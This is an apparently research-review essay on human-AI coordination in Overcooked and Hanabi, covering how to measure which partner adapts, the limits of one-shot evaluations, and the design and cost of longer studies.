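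A model trained for both success and brevity sent human listeners messages that became 41% shorter over a game with photographs, while the listeners' success rose by 16%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. A model trained only for success used 7% more words by the end, and one trained only for brevity was harder to understand.

By the last time a picture came up, people also responded faster to this model than to the others. Vaduguru and colleagues treat this as a sign that the descriptions had become easier to interpret, but shorter messages also take less time to read.

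These games had only four pictures, and the model always spoke while the person listened. People could learn the model's names for the pictures but could not propose their own, so the experiment did not test whether the model would adopt a name its partner proposed, which GPT-5 often failed to do.

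## Who carries the coordination burden, and how can it be measured?

If the agent is fixed, the person carries the whole coordination burden. If both can adapt, either one could carry most of the burden, and the team's score won't show which.

Working with a partner takes three kinds of effort. The first is doing the task, such as fetching onions and delivering soup. The second is changing one's behaviour, for example by taking a longer route or switching to the partner's counter. The third is the mental effort of making those changes, which includes watching the partner, remembering its habits and holding back one's own. The second and third make up the coordination burden.

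Suppose an agent in Coordination Ring delivers eight of the team's ten soups and always travels clockwise. The person delivers the other two, backs up whenever they meet, and after several collisions starts going clockwise as well. The person has done all the adjusting, even though the agent made most of the deliveries. A week later, the person may still go clockwise but no longer have to think about it, so the same change in behaviour takes much less mental effort.

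### Measuring adjustment in a string quartet

Music is one of the few settings where researchers have directly measured how much each partner adjusts to the others. When two musicians try to play a note together, one is usually a few milliseconds late. Each can shorten or lengthen the time to their next note by a fraction of the gap, called the correction gain. If the gap is 20 milliseconds and the gains are 0.7 and 0.3, one player makes up 14 milliseconds and the other makes up 6, which closes the gap.

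In general, if the players' gains are g₁ and g₂, a gap of A shrinks to (1 − g₁ − g₂)A by the next note, plus some new random error. Precision therefore depends only on the sum of the gains and is highest when they add up to 1. Two players who each correct half the gap are exactly as precise as a pair in which one player does all the correcting, so a listener couldn't tell the two pairs apart by how well they keep together.

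*Optimal feedback correction in string quartet synchronization* (Wing, Endo and colleagues, 2014) used a four-player version of this model to study two professional quartets. Each quartet played a 48-note passage by Haydn 15 times, with unrehearsed variations in timing. In one quartet, the first violinist had an average gain of 0.113, compared with 0.208 for the other three players, who adjusted most strongly to her. In the other quartet, the first violinist's gain (0.231) was about the same as the other players' (0.226).

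A high gain doesn't always mean a player is following someone. In both quartets, the cellist adjusted more to the others than they did to the cellist. Wing and colleagues suggest this may be because the cello part had awkward leaps that left the player catching up. The model explained only 34% of the variation in the gaps between players in one quartet and 14% in the other.

This method works because all four musicians are supposed to play each note at the same moment, so every gap is an error that somebody has to correct. Two cooks do different jobs at different times, so researchers need another way to see how one responds to the other.

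### Constructive interdependence

In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) proposed counting how often one player's action makes the other's possible. They use STRIPS, a notation from automated planning, to describe the kitchen as a list of facts, such as "this counter is empty". Each action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before a player can take it, and effects, the facts it changes. When an effect of one player's action is a precondition of a later action by the other, the two actions form an interdependence. The player who acts first is the giver and the other is the receiver.

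An interdependence is constructive if it serves the goal and does not loop. It serves the goal if the object involved ends up in something the team was trying to produce, such as a delivered soup. It loops if the giver later gets the object back in the same state, or if the receiver had already held it in that state.

Suppose one cook in Counter Circuit puts an onion on the middle counter. This makes "onion on counter" true, which is the precondition for the other cook to pick it up. How the exchange counts depends on what happens next.

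| What the second cook does | Result |
|---|---|
| Picks up the onion and puts it in a soup that the team delivers | One constructive exchange |
| Picks up the onion, but it never ends up in a delivered soup | One exchange, not constructive |
| Picks up the onion and puts it back, and the first cook takes it again | Two exchanges, neither constructive |
| Leaves the onion where it is | An offer that the second cook did not take up |

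### What happened to people's offers

Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 university students, five for a pilot and 31 for the final study. Each person played 16 one-minute rounds, each with a different trained agent. The agents came from four methods, FCP (fictitious co-play), MEP, HSP and COLE, which all use a varied population of training partners. Some rounds took place in Counter Circuit, where each cook can work alone, and others in Forced Coordination, where the two must work together.

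| Agent | Optional: exchanges the person started | Optional: offers the agent did not take up | Required: exchanges the person started | Required: offers the agent did not take up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 60% | 70% | 45% | 38% |
| MEP | 67% | 82% | 44% | 40% |
| HSP | 52% | 81% | 43% | 41% |
| FCP | 58% | 98% | 44% | 37% |

In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, people started more than half of the exchanges with each agent, and the agents left most of those offers unused. COLE had the highest average score with people there, at 76 points, but its teams averaged fewer than two constructive exchanges per round.

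The team's score was strongly correlated with the number of constructive exchanges where cooperation was required (r = 0.81) but only weakly where it was optional (r = 0.19). The strong correlation is largely a result of the layout of Forced Coordination, where three onions and a dish have to cross the counter for every soup. If a soup earns the usual 20 points, each handover is worth 5. For each of the four agents, the average score divided by the average number of constructive exchanges was between 5.0 and 5.1, so the score and the count are nearly the same measurement in that kitchen. The weak correlation is more informative, because it shows that teams in the optional kitchen could score well with few handovers.

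The figures for unused offers need some caution because the method counts any onion a person puts on the counter as a possible offer, even though the person may only have wanted free hands to fetch a dish. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that some participants preferred to work independently.

They also tested the agents with a scripted partner that kept putting onions on the counter for the agent to cook, so its plan was clear. COLE left 89% of these offers unused and MEP left 76%. HSP and FCP used none of them, and their teams scored nothing. MEP's teams averaged 0.83 constructive exchanges, compared with 6.59 when both partners followed the plan. People's unclear intentions therefore don't fully explain the agents' failure to respond.

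When the agent ignores an offered onion, the person has wasted a trip to the counter. They then have to notice that the onion is still there and decide whether to try again or cook alone. The count of unused offers leaves out this later adjustment, as well as adjustments that involve no object, such as backing out of a corridor to let the agent through.

In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues retrained three of the four kinds of agent with a bonus of 0.3 for each constructive exchange. The agents made more of these exchanges during training and scored about as well as before. No people played with the retrained agents, and because the scores were similar, it is also unclear whether the extra exchanges were useful. A person who wants to pass onions might find such an agent easier to work with, while one who prefers to cook alone might have to deal with unwanted onions.

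### Deliveries and idle time

The simplest way to compare partners is to count what each one does. McDonald and Gonzalez found that people's share of deliveries rose over 20 episodes with a fixed agent while the score stayed flat. That share measures who finished the soups, but it can't be used to tell who adapted, because with a fixed agent the person did all the adapting regardless of how many soups they delivered.

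Other researchers measure how long each partner is idle. In 2019, *Evaluating fluency* set out four standard timing measures for human-robot teams: the person's idle time, the robot's idle time, the time both are active, and functional delay. Functional delay is the time between one partner finishing a step and the other starting the next, and it is negative if the second partner starts before the first has finished.

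Idle time is hard to interpret as a measure of burden. Someone who stands still may be resting, waiting for a slow partner or trying to work out what the partner will do next. Constant movement is also ambiguous, because the person may be spending much of that time walking around the agent.

People's impressions of teamwork don't follow idle time closely either. In *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023) showed online participants videos of a person and a robot arm sharing a workspace, with about 50 viewers for each set of three videos. Changing how long the person stood idle made no clear difference to ratings on seven of eight statements about the team, but viewers considered the person more important to the team when the person was busier. In an earlier study, Hoffman linked more human idle time to better ratings and speculated that viewers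 saw the chance to rest as a benefit.

The clearest result came from videos that varied how long both partners were active or idle at once. Viewers thought the team worked together more fluently when the partners spent more time active together and less time idle together. The data were about 18 times as likely if the videos made a difference as if they did not. But the viewers were watching someone else work and didn't have to keep track of the robot themselves.

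### Asking people about workload

Researchers usually measure mental workload with questionnaires. In the NestRL user study, for example, Biswas and colleagues used seven-point scales for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, success, effort and frustration.

Such scales can detect a burden that doesn't show up in performance. *The effect of human autonomy and robot work pace on perceived workload* (2023) compared assembly work led by the person, by a fast robot and by a slower robot. People reported less mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration when they led than when the fast robot led, but rated their own performance about the same. Mental demand and time pressure were also significantly lower with the slower robot than with the fast one, so some of the benefit of leading may have come from being able to work more slowly.

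A workload score combines the effort of the task with the effort of coordinating. If an agent takes over most of the cooking but forces the person to keep dodging it, the two changes could cancel out in the score. *When robots reshape teams* (2026) argues similarly that a search and rescue robot can reduce a person's workload by doing simple jobs, but that this reduction shows little about how the robot helps the team work together.

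The *Team Workload Questionnaire (TWLQ)* measures the demands of working in a team. Researchers developed it with 216 members of sports teams, then gave it to 14 pairs after a simulated search and rescue task with drones. In a cooking game, researchers could also compare two agents that do the same amount of cooking, one that shares the person's conventions and one that does not. The difference in reported workload would be a better estimate of the effort needed to adjust.

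### Asking people whether their partner adapted

The NestRL questionnaire also asked people directly how well their partner had adapted to their actions and strategy, but people can misjudge this. In the study of unused offers, participants rated the statement "My partner responded to my attempts to work with them" after each round. In the optional kitchen, the average rating was 3.33 out of 5, significantly above the neutral midpoint (p = 0.003), although the agents had left at least 70% of people's offers unused.

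The mildly positive rating might reflect the few exchanges that succeeded, or participants may have counted an agent as responsive when it kept out of their way. The test also treated 169 ratings from at most 31 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. An average rating a little above neutral is weak evidence that an agent adapts, and one participant in the CooT study even praised a fixed agent for learning fast.

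### A crossing test

None of these measures shows how much of a team's improvement comes from each partner's changes. One way to estimate this is to pair the starting version of each partner with the practiced version of the other. The invented scores below illustrate this crossing test.

| | Agent before practice | Agent after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Person before practice | 40 | 50 |
| Person after practice | 70 | 90 |

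The team's score has improved by 50 points, from 40 to 90. If we first replace the early person with the late one, the score rises by 30, and then replacing the agent adds 20. If we replace the agent first, the score rises by 10, and then replacing the person adds 40. Averaged over the two orders, the person contributes (30 + 40)/2 = 35 points and the agent contributes (20 + 10)/2 = 15. Game theorists call each of these averages a Shapley value.

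The four scores contain more information than the averages. Suppose each mixed pair had scored 30 instead. Each partner would then get credit for 25 points, but either partner's changes alone would have made the team worse. This could happen if the pair had developed a private convention that neither early partner could follow.

A crossing test also needs a measure of effort, because the credit each partner gets doesn't show how much of the burden they carried. The person might earn 35 points by noticing after one episode that the agent always uses the left counter, or by concentrating hard for an hour.

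Biologists use a similar method, the time-shift experiment, to study how parasites and their hosts evolve in response to each other. *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* explains that testing only hosts and parasites from the same time can hide the changes, because each side's new adaptation offsets the other's. Researchers therefore freeze samples of both and later test each against the other's past and future forms. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* describes one such experiment with bacteria and the viruses that infect them. The bacteria were most resistant to viruses from the past and least resistant to viruses from 15 bacterial generations in the future.

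Researchers can save a copy of an agent before practice and restore it later, but they can't return a person to the way they were before practice. Novices have to stand in for the early person, which creates several problems:

- Novices are different people, so the experiment needs random assignment and large enough groups to average out differences in skill.
- The late agent has adapted to someone else. If its changes suit only that person's habits, a novice may do worse with it than the original person would have done before practice.
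- Practised people have also gained general skill, so another group has to practise with a different agent for comparison.
- Everyone starts learning again as soon as the test begins. The test has to be short, and the agent should stop adapting while it lasts.

With a fixed agent, the early and late agents are identical, so the person gets credit for the whole improvement.

### Does it matter if the person does the adjusting?

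People adjust to partners all the time, often with little effort. Someone can learn to keep out of one corner in a few seconds, whereas retraining an agent may take thousands of simulated games. An agent that stays the same is also easier to learn, and the pair can't get stuck repeatedly switching in response to each other.

People also seem willing to take on extra effort when it helps the pair. In *Rationality in Joint Action*, Török, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2019) had pairs move an object across a touch screen, with a choice of paths that divided the work differently. People tended to choose the path that took the least total effort for the pair, rather than simply the one that was shortest for themselves or for their partner.

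In a follow-up, *Computing Joint Action Costs*, the researchers expected people to weigh both partners' costs equally when neither had higher status. They also considered that people might care more about equal contributions than about efficiency, but noted that recent results did not support the idea that people try to be fair on every trial. *Dyads use heuristics to minimise time costs during joint action* (2025) describes it as well established that people tend to minimise the pair's effort, even when this means more work for the person choosing.

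By this standard, it's reasonable for the person to adjust if that takes less total effort. But it's often better for the agent to adjust, because an agent doesn't get tired or frustrated. If the agent can learn to use the person's counter quickly and reliably, the pair's total effort is lower when the agent adjusts. The experiments also involved pairs of people making simple choices where they could see the effort each option required, so they don't show that people would remain as willing to adjust over months with an agent that never adjusts in return.

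Someone who has spent ten episodes learning an agent's habits may have to start again when the developer releases a new version. If a thousand people use the agent, they all have to relearn it, whereas a change that made the agent adapt to its users would need to be developed only once. Some people will also find adjusting harder than others do, and an average score can hide their difficulty.

Another risk is that people will give up something useful. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* warns that repeated exposure to AI advice can erode the distinct knowledge that made a person a good complement to the AI. Something similar could happen in Counter Circuit, where it is more efficient to pass onions over the counter. A person who tries this and sees the agent leave the onions there may sensibly go back to carrying them around the counter. The collisions and wasted trips would stop, and the person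 would report less effort, but the team would have settled on the slower plan.

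## Do one-shot evaluations misstate long-run teamwork?

One-shot evaluations can misstate long-run teamwork because each person plays a given agent only once or very briefly, so the score measures how well the agent works with people who are new to it. If people improve faster with some agents than with others, the best partner for a first game may not be the best for a twentieth. Nobody knows how often this happens, because few studies have followed the same pairs for long.

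### The usual test

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) reported a typical test in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They recruited 73 people online to play Overcooked. After a tutorial round, each person was assigned one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, and played one episode there with an agent from each of six training methods, in random order. An episode lasted 200 time steps, half as long as in Carroll and colleagues' tests. The median session took 34 minutes, including a short questionnaire after each episode. The researchers' own method, which trains an agent with varied partners in many kitchens, had the highest average score.

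For each method, the software picked one of eight agents that had trained from different random starts. This makes the result less dependent on one lucky training run, but each agent played with only about five people per kitchen. The scores therefore measure a training method more than any particular partner. Agents from the same method can have different habits. In one situation in Coordination Ring, some agents from one of the six methods set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. Someone who played twice with agents from the same method might have to learn new habits the second time.

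In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), forty people played 60-second episodes of Overcooked without knowing which agent was which, and the researchers balanced the order. Their method trains an agent with partners that avoid particular situations and so find other ways to do the job. This agent had the highest scores in all five kitchens and the fewest collisions per delivery. Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that it adapts flexibly to different people. But in such a short game, an agent whose habits suited most people from the start would produce the same result.

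Both papers also tested their agents with human proxies, models that imitate recorded human play. Zhang and colleagues trained their test proxies on three to five recordings per kitchen. Each proxy is a small network that chooses an action from the current situation alone, and its weights stay frozen during the test, so with a fixed agent it will do no better on average in its twentieth episode than in its first. Running thousands of episodes makes the average more precise, but it can't show what a person would have learned. A proxy that adapts, like NestRL's level-1 partners, would at least produce a learning curve, though the curve would depend on the designer's assumptions about how people learn.

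Hanabi researchers use proxies for human players too. In the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), teams of proxies and other models of human play either coordinated very well or failed completely. With results this uneven, the average over a few games depends heavily on how many of them fail.

### Why people rotate between agents

If everyone plays every agent, a group of unusually skilled players can't give one agent an unfair advantage. Random order also evens out the effect of general practice. With six agents, each one comes after 2.5 other episodes on average, so if every earlier episode adds 2 points to a person's score, each agent's average rises by the same 5 points.

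But the person plays only one episode with each agent, so they can't use what they learned about its route or favourite pot. Where people do meet an agent again, hiding its identity makes learning about it harder, because they may not recognise it.

Hu and colleagues deliberately limited learning in their test of other-play. Each person played one game with each agent, and the order alternated "to prevent any adaptation advantages". Because some decks are much harder than others, they used each shuffled deck twice, with a different person and agent each time. The other-play agent did better than the self-play agent on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three (p = 0.004). Teams lost all their lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent.

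This design suited zero-shot coordination, which Hu and colleagues distinguish from research on agents that learn about a partner as they play. The result is a problem only if someone uses it to choose a partner for a hundred games.

Rotation doesn't remove every after-effect. A person who has just learned to go clockwise with one agent may collide with the next. Random order spreads these collisions across the agents, but an agent's score still depends partly on which others are in the test.

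### When the curves cross

Suppose people score 100 with agent A in every game. With agent B, they score 70 in the first game, improve by 10 points each game, and level off at 130.

| Game | Score with A | Score with B | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70 | 100 | 70 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 340 |
| 5 | 100 | 110 | 500 | 450 |
| 7 | 100 | 130 | 700 | 700 |
| 8 | 100 | 130 | 800 | 830 |
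| 20 | 100 | 130 | 2,000 | 2,390 |

A leads by 30 points in a one-game test and by an average of 15 points per game in a four-game test. B scores more than A from game 5 on, but its total doesn't pass A's until game 8. The better choice therefore depends on how long the partnership will last, and A is still better for someone who plans to play five games.

An agent that leads in the first game will still lead in game *n* if its head start is bigger than the extra improvement people have made with the other agent by then. This is always true if both curves are flat, if they rise in parallel, or if people improve faster with the agent that is already ahead. In the example, A starts 30 points ahead, but by game 5 people have gained 40 points with B and none with A, so B leads by 10.

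A slightly longer test may not be enough. Three games would show that scores with B were rising but not where they would level off. If they stopped rising at 95, B would never catch up.

In the two-counter game, designing agents for first meetings could lead to this kind of mistake. With a stranger, the agent that always takes the long way round averages 7 points an episode and the agent that always goes left averages 5. But if the stranger moves to the left counter after a miss, the always-left agent averages a total of 95 points over ten episodes, compared with 70 for the long-way agent. A one-episode test would favour the long-way agent, which gives the person nothing useful to learn.

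### Repeated games with Hanabi experts

In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested the same two Hanabi agents in single and repeated games. Both drew on about 240,000 recorded games between people. The baseline had learned a best response to a model that imitates those players. The newer agent, piKL3, had trained with models of stronger players, stayed closer to human habits and searched ahead during play.

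In the first experiment, 56 people of mixed ability played one game with each agent and one with a human expert, without knowing who their partner was. In the second, experts knew which agent they were playing with. They played up to 20 games and switched agents after every game, so each expert played with any one agent at most about ten times.

| | Baseline | piKL3 |
|---|---|---|
| All 56 people, one game with each agent | 16.73 | 17.18 |
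| The 14 self-described experts among them | 16.93 | 19.29 |
| Experts in the repeated games | 21.21 | 22.23 |

The repeated-game averages come from 111 games with the baseline and 113 with piKL3. The paper gives no scores by game number, so readers can't tell whether scores stayed steady or rose sharply over the first few games.

Experts scored higher in the repeated games than in the single ones, and the gap between the agents was smaller. This could be because people learned to play with both agents, especially the weaker one. But the groups were recruited separately, and only players in the repeated games knew which agent they had. A team that loses all its lives scores 0, so with 14 experts, losing one game that would otherwise have scored 23 lowers the average by 1.6 points.

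piKL3 had the higher average among experts both times, which is slight evidence against a change in ranking. The results are also only weak evidence that piKL3 is better. The reported p-value for the repeated games is 0.097, which matches a one-sided test that treats every game as independent. A two-sided test would give about 0.19. But games by the same person are not independent, and as few as 12 people could have played all 224 games.

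Alternating the agents also made it harder to see what people learned about each one. The two agents drew on the same recordings, so practice with one probably helped with the other. The researchers could still look for a trend by plotting their existing scores in order of play.

### Has practice ever changed the ranking?

The clearest case comes from the bottle-clearing robots of Nikolaidis and colleagues. The robot that failed early earned more over three rounds than the cautious one, although the cautious robot's expected first-round result was better. Evaluators using a one-round test could easily have picked the wrong robot. But the researchers designed the task so that an early failure would teach people something valuable, and the result therefore doesn't show how common such reversals are.

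Other studies show that improvement can depend on the partner, but they don't show one partner overtaking another. Deliveries rose over five episodes with NestRL and stayed roughly flat with PACE. By the fourth game in one of Paleja and colleagues' kitchens, people who could edit their agent were ahead of those who could only view it, although both groups had started with the same agent. Testing only the first game would not have shown that difference.

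McDonald and Gonzalez, however, found no significant change in scores over 20 episodes with a fixed agent. If scores stayed flat with most agents, a short test would usually rank them correctly. But the experiment used only one agent, in a kitchen where it could do most of the work itself.

There is good reason to think that rankings can change, but very little evidence about how often they do in games like Overcooked and Hanabi. The review *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* suggests why the evidence is scarce. Only 7 of its 50 works showed mutual adaptation, and only 11 looked beyond a single episode. Even without the 23 single-shot works in which nobody adapted, at least 16 of the remaining 27 observed no more than one episode. These counts are a rough guide to the field, because the reviewers chose works to cover the range of methods rather than to form a representative sample.

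Results from one kind of team may not apply to another, either. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) classified 54 studies from 53 papers by who depends on whom, whether roles are interchangeable, who leads and how information flows. They found five main types of team. In the most common type (18 studies), an AI gives advice and a person decides. That person needs to learn when to trust the advice, whereas someone working with an agent in a kitchen needs to learn where it will walk.

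Hughes and Habli conclude that findings are unlikely to transfer between teams that differ this much. The caution is sensible, but they base it on how the studies describe their teams, not on tests of whether findings transfer. Their survey also labels 20 of the 54 teams "long term", which can be misleading because the label means that such a team would last in real life, even if the experiment was brief.

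### Scores between AIs

Researchers often compare agents by cross-play before, or instead of, testing them with people. Hu and colleagues called it "a cheap proxy" for whether a training method might work with people, but their results show that it can badly overstate how well an agent will do with them. The self-play agent in their human test averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random start, but 9.15 with people.

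Cross-play can also mislead about which agents people will like. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people play Hanabi for *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*. Each person played four games with one agent and then four with another, rating the teamwork after each set. The researchers excluded the first game with each agent from the analysis.

Among the seven agents that did not choose their moves at random, scores with unrelated AIs had no significant correlation with people's ratings (r = 0.05). Including the eighth agent, which moved at random and did badly on both measures, raised the correlation to 0.37. People gave low ratings to the two agents that scored best with unrelated AIs. Even the score people achieved with an agent only weakly predicted how they rated it (r = 0.20).

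This finding is about ratings, so it doesn't show that cross-play fails to predict people's scores. Ratings still matter for long partnerships, because a person who dislikes an agent may stop playing before learning to work with it.

The evidence on scores is mixed. In the CooT study, results with simulated partners predicted results with people poorly. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Kang and colleagues, the method that did best overall in cross-play also did best with human proxies and with people. But people played only short games in those two experiments, so the results don't show whether the agreement holds for practised teams.

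Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, plan to test whether cross-play rankings hold with real people. Two partners land a spacecraft, one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. Neither can land it alone, so a strong agent can't hide a person's progress by doing all the work. If each person plays several games with the same agent, the researchers could see whether the ranking changes with practice.

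### A better design

A study of long-run teamwork should begin with practice at the game itself. People could play alone until their scores level off, so that later gains are less likely to come from learning the controls. Each person would then play many episodes with one agent, and some would meet a new one at the end. For an agent that remembers earlier episodes, the experiment could have four groups, with people assigned at random:

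| Agent's memory | Episodes 1–20 | Episodes 21–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept between episodes | One agent | Same agent |
| Kept between episodes | One agent | New agent |
| Cleared before each episode | One agent | Same agent |
| Cleared before each episode | One agent | New agent |

Clearing the agent's memory makes it a fixed partner, which serves as the control. If scores rise faster when the agent keeps its memory, the difference comes from its adaptation and from how people respond to that adaptation.

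The new agent should come from the same training method but have different habits. Half the people would start with one agent and half with the other, so that any difference in the agents' skill cancels out. If the agent's memory is cleared, the gap in the last four episodes between people who stay and people who switch shows how much of the improvement came from knowing a particular partner. If the agent keeps its memory, a switch also loses what the old agent had learned about the person.

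*Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* recommends comparing each episode with what the better partner could achieve alone. This would help show whether people are contributing more or just working alongside an agent that could do as well without them.

Researchers should report scores for every episode and show individual curves as well as the average, which can hide how people learn. Suppose one sixth of people jump from 70 to 130 points in game 2, another sixth in game 3, and so on up to game 7. Their average rises by 10 points a game, matching the curve for agent B, although nobody improved gradually.

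### What it would cost

A study needs many more participants if each person plays only one agent for the first 20 episodes than if everyone plays both. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two agents. If everyone plays both agents, and people's two scores have a correlation of 0.5, about 34 people are enough. If each person plays only one, researchers need about 128 people in total. Detecting an equally large effect of switching agents, separately for each type of memory, would take about 256.

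A session with practice, 24 one-minute episodes and questionnaires might take an hour. Zhang and colleagues paid an average of $19.46 an hour, or about $800 in total for their 73 participants. At that rate, paying 256 people for an hour each would cost about $5,000. Hanabi would cost much more because its games take longer. In the study by Siu and colleagues, eight games took 30 to 90 minutes with instructions, so 24 could take over four hours and might need several sessions.

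Some people will also drop out or stop trying. McDonald and Gonzalez had to exclude 6 of the 29 people who played with their agent, in a single online session. A longer study that lost one person in five would have to recruit 320 people to end up with 256.

Drop-out can also create a false learning curve. Suppose half of the players always score 60 and half always score 100, for an average of 80. If half of the low scorers leave before the last episode, the average of those who remain is about 87, although nobody has improved. Researchers should therefore report how many players quit with each agent and when, and give a separate curve for those who stayed to the end. Paying for every episode could help keep people playing, as long as they can't reach a cap on the bonus halfway through.

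Screening agents with a short test and running the long one only on the best would reduce the number of long tests, but it would eliminate agent B in the first round. Besides the best agents, the long test should include some that start badly but play consistently, since people may learn to work well with them.
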